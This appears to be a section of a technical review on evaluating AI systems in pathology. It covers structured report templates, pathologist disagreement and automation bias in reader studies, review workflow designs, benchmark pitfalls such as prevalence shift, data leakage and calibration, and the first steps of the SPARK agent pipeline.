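A structured template has clearer benefits because each fact has its own place, which makes omissions visible and lets a program compare numbers by value. On the second test set in REG 2025, teams that divided reports into categories scored about 0.14 higher on BLEU and about 0.18 higher on KEY than teams that treated them as plain text. Part of this advantage must come from the references, which also followed a template.

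A template can also reveal part of the answer. *HiPath* (2026) describes a model that fills in the blanks of a structured report, but in testing, the layout of the blanks came from the reference report. The researchers argue that the layout reveals only which fields to fill in. However, pathologists usually test for hormone receptors after finding breast cancer, so a blank for the receptor result strongly suggests that diagnosis. A fair test would use a template built from information available before the diagnosis.

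Templates also need an "unknown" option like the one in SlideBank's records, because a classifier limited to "present" and "absent" will always pick one. Khan and colleagues' system chooses the findings before it writes any text, so its users can block a field. When they blocked hormone receptor status, which H&E can't show directly, the reports contradicted the patients' clinical records 23% less often than reports from the same network without the planning steps. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a report that doesn't mention receptors can't be wrong about them. But leaving the field blank does little harm, since the laboratory will stain for the receptors anyway.

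## What expert review catches and what it misses

The usual safeguard against a wrong AI-generated finding is to have a pathologist check it. Pathologists catch some errors, but they miss others and flag some correct findings as wrong. How often they make these mistakes depends on how consistently they read slides and on whether they have already seen the AI's answer.

### How often pathologists disagree

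In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 of 240 breast biopsy cases, using one H&E slide per case. The researchers compared the 6,900 diagnoses with those of a three-expert panel. "Atypia" here means abnormal growth that falls short of carcinoma in situ.

| Panel's diagnosis | Participants who agreed | Diagnosed something more severe | Diagnosed something less severe |
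|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Carcinoma in situ | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall diagnostic agreement was 75.3% in a study of pathologists interpreting breast biopsies. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the figures may exaggerate the error rate in ordinary work, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a US government summary.

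Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread the same breast biopsies after six months. They repeated their original diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of carcinomas in situ and 53% of cases with atypia. For atypia, they agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with the panel (48%). Much of the disagreement about atypia therefore seems to come from inconsistent judgement of borderline cases rather than from pathologists consistently applying different definitions.

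### How a panel produces a reference standard

The three experts on the breast panel each first read all 240 cases without seeing the original diagnosis or one another's answers. All three agreed on 180. They settled the other 60 using a modified Delphi method, in which experts discuss their judgements and reasons and then judge again. This took four full-day meetings, which also covered teaching material and the study's design.

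The experts' first readings matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time for atypia. These figures overstate the experts' reliability because the same three people decided the consensus. In 17 cases, the panel was split at first and its final answer differed from the participants' most common one. These cases make up about 7% of the reference diagnoses and are open to reasonable doubt, so a program that disagrees with the reference on them may not be wrong.

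A cheaper method is to take the majority of three independent readings. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) simulated this with readings of 240 moles and melanomas by 187 pathologists. If the first two readers disagreed, a third decided, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis stood.

| | One reading | Up to three readings |
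|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis more severe than the expert consensus | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Diagnosis less severe than the expert consensus | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Total misclassified | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| Agreement between two such diagnoses | 54.8% | 64.3% |

Voting removed half of the overcalls and none of the undercalls. It cancels mistakes that differ from reader to reader, but it can't correct one that most readers share. In the last two rows, agreement rose by nearly 10 points while misclassification fell by 3, so measuring only agreement can overstate the improvement in accuracy.

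The choice of readers mattered more than their number. General pathologists misclassified 52.8% of cases on their own and 40.7% when skin specialists gave second and third opinions. A single skin specialist misclassified 40.5%. For these lesions, sending the slide straight to a skin specialist would work as well as having a general pathologist read it first and two specialists review it.

Second opinions helped more with other tissue. Cutler and Kolter summarise a similar simulation for breast biopsies, in which a second opinion on every case cut misclassification from 24.7% to 18%. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program*, a Chinese study of hormone-receptor and Ki-67 scoring, second opinions raised agreement with the reference scores from 80.9% to 90.9%.

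### Wrong advice about tumour-cell percentages

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) further analyses the same experiment. The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

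Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 H&E image patches. After a two-week break, they estimated the same patches again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the patches. The AI was a real cell detector, accurate on about half the patches and often badly wrong on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells.

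| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error of those overturned judgements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, but around the 25% cutoff, following it did slightly more harm than good. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been on the right side of the cutoff followed the AI to the wrong side. Correct advice from the AI corrected a wrong judgement in only 29.

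Time pressure didn't make overturned judgements more common. It seemed to make them worse, but with 19 in each group and errors that varied widely, that difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the countdown made people lean on the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as

reliance = |assisted − unaided| / (|assisted − AI| + |assisted − unaided|),

which is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

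The 7% is hard to apply to other settings. Its denominator includes every patch on which the AI was right, so the rate among people who received wrong advice must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without AI. Some participants would have crossed the 25% threshold on a second try anyway, and the 38 cases probably include a few of these.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Average confidence also rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when the AI was present. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they checked the AI's output.

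Wrong suggestions can sway radiologists much further. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

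### Why a panel must not see the AI's answer first

People can drift towards a wrong answer without ever accepting it. Across all the tumour-cell estimates, the assisted figure was roughly

0.55 × own unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate,

plus a constant. Suppose three experts would each put a sample at 30% tumour cells, and the AI's figure is 10%. If they see that figure first and weigh it as these participants did, they will settle near 21%. The AI's apparent error then falls from 20 points to 11, although the AI hasn't improved at all. The sample has also dropped below the 25% cutoff, so the panel would now mark the AI's category as correct.

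The real pull may be weaker than 0.44. The AI and the participants looked at the same tissue, so even someone who ignored the advice would sometimes give a second answer closer to it. But any pull favours the AI being tested, and discussion among the experts can't remove it, because all three have moved in the same direction. The experts should finalise their own readings before anyone opens the AI's output. If that output later points to a likely mistake in the reference, a new panel can reread the case, mixed with cases on which the AI and the first panel agreed.

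### Reader studies in which AI helped

This does not mean that AI assistance makes pathologists worse overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eight pathologists from one Chinese hospital each read 658 lung cases with and without a model called PulmoFoundation. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with eight French pathologists and 115 larynx biopsies. Both studies randomised which condition came first and left weeks between the two readings.

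| Study | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Correct diagnoses | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Agreement among readers (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | Invasive cancers found | 82.7% | 88.8% |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | Agreement between pairs of readers (kappa) | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* | Mitosis scores that matched an expert consensus, two readers | 62% and 64% | 76% and 78% |

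In the mitosis study, the readers changed their score in 18% of cases on average and their accuracy rose by 14 percentage points, so at most about 2% of the scores could have changed from right to wrong.

Studies that report only agreement between readers are weaker evidence, because the readers may all be following the same AI suggestions. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, AI assistance raised pathologists' kappa for HER2 from 0.46 to a perfect 1.00.

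The lung trial gives the most detail on what happened when the AI was wrong, which was in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of these (77.5%). That figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without AI. At most 39 of the 120 readings can have been right without AI, so pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in at least 30% of the cases where it contradicted their correct diagnosis.

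The pathologists more often rejected a correct AI answer than accepted a wrong one. Of their roughly 440 remaining errors, about 340 were on readings where the AI had shown them the correct answer. The AI was right 97.7% of the time, so they would have scored higher by copying it. This doesn't show that the hospital could do without them, because the AI answered four set questions about selected cases, and a pathologist also has to notice when a case doesn't fit the question.

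In the larynx study, the eight pathologists made 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer. They missed the cancer in about 54 readings without AI and in 35 with it. In five of the 35, the pathologist had found the cancer unaided but missed it after seeing the AI's incorrect prediction. The screen had marked the prediction as "low confidence" in all five. Some of the less experienced readers followed such predictions even when the AI classified a cancer as normal tissue or mild dysplasia.

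### How many errors remain

Suppose 1% of 10,000 generated reports contain a critical error, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors. The number that get through is

10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 20.

Errors that one expert misses tend to be hard for the next one too. If a second reviewer independently caught 80% of the 20 remaining errors, four would be left, but if the reviewer caught only 30%, 14 would be left. The lung trial supports the lower catch rate. Without AI, the pathologists were wrong in 17% of all readings, but in at least two-thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong.

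Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly object to 2% of the 9,900 sound reports, they produce 198 false alarms alongside 80 real catches, and somebody has to resolve all 278.

An unaided reading in the lung trial took a median of 95 seconds. At that speed, checking 10,000 cases takes about 264 hours, or 3.3 hours for each critical error caught. The trial's pathologists answered only one question per case, so checking a full report would take longer. If the AI improved until only 0.1% of reports had a critical error, reviewers would spend 33 hours for each one caught and would find it harder to stay alert.

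A laboratory might try to avoid this cost by checking a sample. Suppose it reviews 100 random reports and finds no critical error. The highest error rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3%. A handy approximation is 3/n for n reports with no errors. A clean sample of 100 is therefore compatible with almost 300 critical errors in 10,000 reports. To show that the rate is below 1%, the laboratory needs 299 clean reports, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995.

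This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches 80%, the upper limit for 100 clean reports rises to 3.7%.

### Ways to organise the review

Pathologists can use AI software at several points in their work. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, lists a first read, a safety check afterwards, triage and quality assurance as possible roles. It adds that its results can't show which role is best, because no pathologist used the tool in the study. The main review designs differ in which errors they catch and in the resources they require.

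| Design | What the reviewer does | Main weakness | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind first read | Records a diagnosis, then opens the AI's | May still give way afterwards | A full unaided reading |
| AI as second reader | Works as usual and looks again where the AI disagrees | Misses errors that both make | A second look at some cases |
| Mandatory re-measurement | Repeats part of the count or outline | Covers only the part repeated | Minutes per case for a cell count |
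| Seeded errors | Reviews a mix that includes planted mistakes | Planted errors may be easier than real ones | The planted cases |
| Review by exception | Checks only cases that a rule selects | Confident errors get through | Less than full review |

A blind first read does more to record the AI's influence on a pathologist's decision than to prevent it. Participants in the tumour-cell study made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, and many still changed them. But when both readings are on file, a laboratory can see every change and send the important ones to a third person. The laboratory gives up any time the AI might have saved, which was 19 seconds per reading in the lung trial.

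By a rough estimate from the lung figures, an AI second reader would have disagreed with about 15% of the unaided diagnoses. At least 95% of these disagreements would have pointed to a real mistake, and together they would have covered about 90% of the pathologists' errors. But pathologists would not necessarily correct every error the AI flagged. In the actual trial, where they could see the AI's answer from the start, they corrected only 477 of their roughly 880 unaided errors. A less accurate AI would also raise many more false alarms.

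Recounting the marked cells is the most direct defence against anchoring on the AI's number, because it gives the reviewer new evidence. It is too slow to do for every case, so it makes sense to require it when the result is close to a treatment cutoff, whether or not the reviewer agrees with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. If reviewers can accept a percentage with one click but must recount to reject it, they will accept wrong percentages too often.

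A laboratory can measure its reviewers' catch rate, which the calculations above assumed to be 80%, by seeding errors for them to find. If it plants 50 errors and the reviewers find 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 66% to 90%. If they also find 24 real errors in the same batch, there were probably about 24 / 0.80 = 30, leaving about six undetected. Published trials of this method in pathology review are hard to find, although the mammography experiment worked in much the same way. The planted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, including omissions and wrong grades, and the laboratory must use copies of old cases so that no false report can reach a patient.

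How well review by exception works depends on the rule for selecting cases. In the skin simulation, getting second opinions only on diagnoses of melanoma didn't reduce misclassification, because melanomas that the first reader missed were never sent for review. Getting a second opinion whenever the first pathologist wanted one cut misclassification to 45.5%, nearly as low as the 44.8% for reviewing every case, and pathologists wanted one in only 43% of readings.

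With AI, the rule for skipping a second review is usually based on a confidence score. Guo and colleagues propose that a biopsy with a confident "malignant" prediction could skip review by a second pathologist, while the first still signs the report. In 250 consecutive biopsies, 172 would have qualified, and all 172 were malignant. The team had required at least 99% to be correct, but 172 correct predictions are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 1.7%. They also chose the score cutoff using the same patients, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones. A laboratory that adopts such a rule should keep sending a random sample of the exempt cases for full review.

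### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who receives only the finished text can catch contradictions and odd wording, but not a tumour that the report leaves out. Seeing how the software worked isn't enough either: when a cell biologist graded agents' code and figures, the grades didn't predict which results were right. The reviewer needs:

- the whole slide at full magnification, with any other stains and the clinical history;
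- the region outline and the marked cells behind every number;
- a map of the tissue that the software examined;
- the AI's confidence, and how often it has been right at that level.

The order in which pathologists see the material matters as much as what they see, and the slide should come first. The display also has to make warnings hard to ignore. The French pathologists had a tutorial, a written guide, a confidence percentage, a high or low label and a heat map, and some still followed the AI's low-confidence errors. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence cases. A stronger safeguard would hide the AI's diagnosis in these cases until the pathologist has entered their own. Pathologists would lose little, because the AI's low-confidence predictions didn't improve their agreement with the reference in that study (kappa 0.52 without AI and 0.53 with it).

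## What a benchmark score says about performance on real cases

Pathologists need a lot of time to review every AI output, so researchers mostly compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers. A score of 95% means the system was right on 95% of those cases with the settings the researchers chose. Its accuracy on next month's biopsies, which is what a hospital wants to know, can be much lower.

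### How common the disease is

Suppose a program detects cancer with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Researchers often build test sets in which half the cases are cancer, so that they have plenty of cases with and without it. In a hospital, perhaps 5% of biopsies contain cancer. The table shows the results for 2,000 cases in each setting.

| | Half have cancer | 5% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
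| Cancers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cancers flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Cancer-free cases flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a flagged case has cancer | 95% | 50% |
| Chance that an unflagged case is clear | 95% | 99.7% |

If p is the share of cases with the disease, the chance that a positive result is right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The program hasn't changed, and its overall accuracy is 95% in both columns, but in the hospital half its alarms are false.

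Some summary scores change with how common the disease is among the test cases. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Its Matthews correlation, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, is 0.70 when half the cases are malignant and 0.56 when a tenth are. Readers therefore can't use such a score to compare two programs tested on different mixes of cases.

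### Clear cases and chosen images

Leaving difficult cases out of a test set changes the measured sensitivity and specificity. REG 2025, for example, excluded equivocal biopsies. If a program finds 99% of obvious cancers and 70% of borderline ones, its sensitivity is about 98% on a test set in which 5% of the cancers are borderline, but about 90% in a hospital where 30% are borderline.

*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis from several photographs of one lesion, which is closer to a pathologist's work than answering a question about a single image. The benchmark has 436 cases from a library for training pathologists and 800 from published atlases. Models either name the disease or choose it from ten options, which include its classic look-alikes where possible. The researchers ask each multiple-choice question ten times, changing the order of the options each time.

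The table gives percentages for four proprietary models and for Qwen3.5-9B, the open model that did best on multiple choice. The naming score gives half credit for a closely related disease. "Cancers missed" is the share of malignant or in situ lesions that the model classified as benign or as not a tumour.

| Model | Naming, teaching cases | Naming, atlas cases | Right option, atlas | Right option in all ten orders, atlas | Cancers missed, atlas |
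|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.2 | 41.6 | 68.5 | 49.1 | 21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43.9 | 28.8 | 52.9 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 43.5 | 27.6 | 57.1 | 37.1 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.5 | 19.8 | 46.6 | 24.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.7 | 18.6 | 41.7 | 14.2 | 44.0 |

On the teaching cases, the highest average multiple-choice score was 78.3%, and the highest share of cases answered correctly in all ten orderings of the options was 61.7%. The second measure is strict, since a model with an independent 95% chance of being right each time would pass only about 60% of the cases. Still, a diagnosis that changes when the options are reordered depends partly on something other than the tissue.

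These conditions favour the models. For the teaching cases, four pathologists photographed each slide and agreed on the most representative fields, so a model never had to find the tumour. The researchers call this "textbook-level" reasoning. They expected the atlas pictures to be easier still, but on the 347 diseases that both sources cover, the proprietary models' multiple-choice scores were 13 points lower on the atlas cases. The two sets also differ in image reproduction and in their wrong answer options, so the cause is unclear. Because scores differed this much between two curated collections, neither score is a good estimate of performance in another setting.

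### Patients the model has already seen

A model can also score well because its training data included the test patients. Most public slides that come with reports are from TCGA, so teams keep drawing both training and test data from it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared patient codes across datasets in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*. The WSI-Bench training set contained 83.1% of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test set, 92.3% of those in the SlideBench test set, and all of those in the WSI-VQA test set.

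Splitting the data by patient solves only part of the problem. WSI-VQA's training and test sets share no patients, but every hospital in the test set also supplied training slides, so a model can still exploit features specific to each hospital.

To measure the effect on scores, the team ran WSI-LLaVA, a model trained on WSI-Bench, on the SlideBench questions. It scored 3 to 8 points higher on patients from its training set than on new ones, but this is weak evidence for a gap of that size. In the largest comparison, the model was right on 65.9% of 325 items from familiar patients and 62.1% of 58 items from new ones, and the margin of error on that difference is more than 13 points either way. The team stresses that the model did better on familiar patients in all four comparisons, but the comparisons overlap, and one contains another.

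Published SlideBench scores don't show whether having test patients in the training data raises a model's score. The top score, 89.6%, belongs to a model whose training data included 92.3% of the test patients. But SlideChat scored 81.2% with none of the test patients in its training data, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with 94.3% of them.

Leakage can happen even earlier, when a foundation model is trained on slides that outsiders can't check. The team found that a simple classifier using features from TITAN, one such model, identified the right patient 20.3% of the time, 65 times the rate expected by chance. They suggest using this kind of test to detect hidden overlap. But a model should produce similar features for two slides of the same tumour even if it was trained on neither, so a high score wouldn't prove that it had been trained on them. Testing on new, unpublished slides is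 safer.

### Questions that don't need the slide

Models such as Gemini-3-Pro can answer many pathology questions without the images, and specialised training can make models better at this. On one set of questions, Patho-R1 scored 11.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, the general model it is based on, when both had the images, and 17.3 points higher when neither did. Much of its improvement may therefore come from better guessing. Zhang and colleagues, who ran that comparison, then removed invalid questions, duplicates and those that language models could answer from the text, which left 6,356 of 13,139 questions.

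Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, built a benchmark called CleanSlide, in which no patient or hospital appears in both the training and test data. They also tested each model with a blank image in place of the slide. On the questions that three general models had answered wrong by vote without an image, SlideChat scored 44.7% with the slide and 41.0% with the blank image. Their own model, PairSlide, scored 67.4% with the slide and 57.8% with the blank image.

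The paper's headline figure for PairSlide, a gain of 15.29% from image evidence, is not the difference between those two scores, which is 9.6 points. It comes from a formula that combines accuracy with the slide, a, and accuracy with the blank, b:

a × (a − b) / (1 − b) = 0.674 × 0.096 / 0.422 ≈ 0.153.

A high blank score isn't necessarily a fault, because pathologists also use their knowledge of which diseases are common in each organ. But a hospital that pays for slide analysis needs to know what the slide adds.

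Matched pairs test more directly whether a model uses the tissue or only the wording of the question. CleanSlide asked the same question about two slides of the same cancer type from the same hospital, where one patient's report recorded a finding such as necrosis and the other's recorded its absence. A model that relies only on the wording will give the same answer twice. When PairSlide gave different answers, it matched them to the right slides 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it does use the tissue, but not very reliably.

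### Twenty-four slides that count as six

Benchmarks often provide less evidence than their size suggests. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) examined a benchmark for software that detects blur, folds, air bubbles and pen marks. It has 24 slides with millions of pixels, which researchers normally pool into one F1 score, but four of the slides held 70% of the annotated pixels that counted towards the score.

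The Kish effective sample size converts such an uneven set into an equivalent number of equally weighted slides. If w₁ to wₙ are the numbers of scored pixels on the n slides, it is

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

For 24 equal slides, the answer is 24. If four slides held 17.5% of the pixels each and the other twenty held 1.5% each, it would be

1 / (4 × 0.175² + 20 × 0.015²) ≈ 7.9.

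The real distribution was even more uneven, with 27% of the pixels on one slide, and the effective size was 6.2. One detector had an F1 of 0.688, with a 95% interval of 0.468 to 0.843. A score that uncertain is little help in predicting how the detector would do on other slides.

Because a pooled F1 isn't an average, the usual formulas for a margin of error don't apply. Resampling works instead:

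1. For each patient, save each system's counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives.
2. Draw patients at random until there are as many as in the original set. The same patient can come up more than once, and all of a patient's slides stay together.
3. Add up the counts and calculate both systems' scores on this draw.
4. Record the difference between the scores.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

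Moutselos and Maglogiannis resampled whole slides 20,000 times, each time drawing 13 with artifacts and 11 without, as in the real set. Resampling by patient matters whenever each patient contributes several slides or questions. If a system answers ten questions about each of 100 patients, the worst case is that it gets all ten right for some patients and all ten wrong for the rest. The 1,000 answers then carry only as much information as 100 independent answers. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 1,000 answers were independent.

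Scoring both systems on the same draws of slides can reveal a small difference even when each score is very uncertain, because a hard slide lowers both scores. Adding a training objective to the detector raised its F1 by 0.016, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.034, and the improvement reappeared when the researchers trained the detector again. Shared draws help less when the systems fail on different slides. The detector's inventors had reported that it beat a rival called GrandQC by 0.784 to 0.762. In the new study, a rebuilt version lost by 0.062, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.213 to a win of 0.068, so the test can't establish which is better.

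Resampling also can't measure chance variation between training runs. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave false-positive rates of 4.2% and 2.8% on clean slides, so developers who claim a small improvement should train each version more than once.

### Patch size, magnification and tissue masks

Researchers often use a general-purpose model as the baseline for a specialised system. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) found that the usual way of showing a slide to such a model works poorly. Earlier studies cut out patches of 224 by 224 pixels at 20×, sent each to a separate run of the model and took a majority vote. The team instead sent 20 patches of 896 by 896 pixels at 10× together, each covering 64 times as much tissue as one of the earlier patches.

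| How GPT-5 received the slide | Cancer type, TCGA | Organ | Cancer type, CPTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches, separate votes | 15.1% | 38.1% | – |
| Small patches together | 23.8% | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Large patches together | 39.5% | 62.9% | 36.5% |

Patch size changed the ranking. An agent that uses GPT-5 to zoom around the slide scored 32.3% on the TCGA cancers, twice the score of GPT-5 given small patches, but lower than that of GPT-5 given large ones.

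The team chose its settings using the TCGA and organ questions, so the gains there are somewhat overstated. It did not use CPTAC, a separate public collection, to choose them. On CPTAC, larger patches raised GPT-5's score by only 3.8 points, which could be chance, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 32.5% to 55.9%. The best settings also depend on the task. Prostate cancer grading, which requires cell detail, worked better at higher magnification. A fair comparison would tune every system on one set of cases and score them all on another. Agent benchmarks such as SlideQuest and BIABench add another setting, the software around the language model.

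A setting can also distort the results for one type of case. The tissue mask that Moutselos and Maglogiannis used discarded only 2.6% of the air bubbles but 41.4% of the blurred area, because blurred tissue is pale. The detector's sensitivity to blur was 0.892 on the area left after masking and 0.527 on the full area. The mask was not in the published method, so a team following that method exactly could report either figure.

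### New hospitals, rare diseases and patient subgroups

External test sets come from hospitals that supplied no training data, which removes the advantage of a familiar patient or stain. PairSlide scored 77.8% on all the CleanSlide test questions, but 59.0% and 57.6% on two external sets, BCNB and CPTAC. The questions differ between the sets, so the new hospitals may account for only part of the drop. External scores should also be compared with scores on a blank image. SmartPath-R1 answered 48.2% of the BCNB questions correctly with the slides and 51.2% without them.

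Rare diseases barely affect an average score. If a disease accounts for one case in 200, a program that never recognises it can still score 99.5%. A benchmark of 1,000 cases would include about five examples, and a program that got all five right could still have a true error rate as high as 45% on that disease.

*CaseScope* covers 843 diseases. More than 90% of those in the teaching set have only one case, but the benchmark can still compare groups of diseases. The atlases include 453 diseases that are missing from the teaching library, which concentrated on common ones. Proprietary models scored 11.4 points lower at naming these 453 diseases than at naming those found in both sources, but they did no worse on them in multiple choice. Seeing the right name in a list evidently helps with an unfamiliar disease, but a pathologist's request doesn't include one.

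An average can also hide poor accuracy in one group of patients. If a program is right for 95% of 900 patients in one group and 70% of 100 in another, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. Hospital signatures can contribute to such gaps. Howard and colleagues found that a model can predict a patient's ethnicity from the signature, because hospitals treat different populations. Researchers should report results separately by age, sex, ancestry and hospital, with the number of patients in each group. Even at 90% accuracy, the margin of error for a group of 100 is about 6 percentage points, so a small study will detect only large differences.

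### Calibration and abstention

A program's stated probability also depends on how common the disease was in its training data. Suppose a calibrated program, developed on cases of which half were cancers, gives a biopsy an 80% chance of cancer. Those are odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of the hospital's biopsies contain cancer, the odds have to be multiplied by 0.05/0.95:

4 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21,

which is a probability of 17%. A biopsy at the program's old cutoff of 50% now has a 5% chance of cancer. The correction assumes that cancers look the same in both places and only their frequency differs.

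*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* recommends first estimating the local disease frequency, then using it to recalibrate the scores and choose the cutoff and performance measure. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns a contest to find early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, also emphasizes recalibration, the decision rule and the performance estimate. After recalibrating, a laboratory should check the calibration on its own cases.

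A program can also leave a case to a pathologist when it is unsure. *CaseScope* allows a rough test of one possible rule, which is to answer only if the choice stays the same in all ten option orders. Qwen3.5-9B was right in all ten orders on 17.9% of the teaching cases, and no open model gave the same answer in all ten on more than 21.8%. So when Qwen3.5-9B was fully consistent, it was right at least 82% of the time, compared with 50.6% for a single answer. But the rule would leave about four-fifths of the cases unanswered.

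A study of abstention should therefore report the share of cases answered as well as the accuracy on them, though both figures may differ in a hospital. If a program abstains on 5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, it will abstain on 8.5% of a test set in which 10% of the cases are hard. In a hospital where 40% are hard, it will abstain on 19%, leaving pathologists more than twice the share of cases. Abstention also fails when the program gives a wrong answer a high confidence score, as may happen with a disease that was missing from its training data.

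### Ranking systems and ruling them out

Benchmarks are better at comparing systems than at predicting their accuracy in a hospital. The 32 models scored differently on the two parts of CaseScope but ranked in a similar order on both (rank correlation 0.83 for multiple choice). But a ranking applies only to the kind of task tested. SlideChat beat GPT-5 by 70.5% to 61.9% on SlideBench, whose questions SlideChat's developers wrote. SlideChat scored 3.3% when asked to identify the cancer type on TCGA slides.

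A poor result on easy cases is also more informative than a good one. GPT-5.6-luna called 46.4% of the malignant or in situ lesions in the atlases benign or not a tumour, although the pictures were meant to show the disease clearly. That is enough to reject it for unsupervised triage without a trial. A low miss rate alone, however, is not a reason to use a system. Qwen2-VL-7B missed only 3.3% of such lesions in the teaching set, but it also labelled 89.9% of the harmless cases malignant or borderline. Researchers should check that a system had a fair test before rejecting it. GPT-5 scored 15.1% on cancer types largely because it was shown tiny patches one at a time.

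## Testing research discoveries made by automated slide analysis

Researchers can't check a new discovery against known answers, as they can with a benchmark. If a system reports that patients live longer when lymphocytes cluster at the edge of a tumour, researchers have to check each step that led to the claim and then test it in other patients. These checks matter more now that agents can invent, program and test a thousand tissue features with little human effort, because some of those features will correlate with patients' survival by chance.

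### How SPARK gets from an idea to an association

SPARK is a system of language-model agents from University Hospital Cologne and several partners. Trost, Zhang and colleagues described it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The table follows the steps in Scripps AI Enablement's *SPARK*, a summary of the paper, and adds an error that can occur at each step.

| Step | How SPARK does it | What can go wrong |
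|---|---|---|
| Find the cells | Software outlines the tissue and sorts cells into seven types | Wrong cell labels affect everything that follows |
| Propose ideas | OpenAI's o1 model suggests them, and other agents refine them and remove duplicates | The idea is too vague to measure |
| Write the code | Claude Sonnet turns each idea into measurements, called parameters, in up to three attempts | The code measures something else |
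| Screen the parameters | An agent looks for bias and instability | A stable parameter can still be wrong |
| Combine the results | Software calculates one value per patient | An average hides a small but important region |
| Look for associations | The team compares the values with tumour grade, spread to lymph nodes, biomarkers and survival | The match is due to chance, the hospital or another difference between patients |

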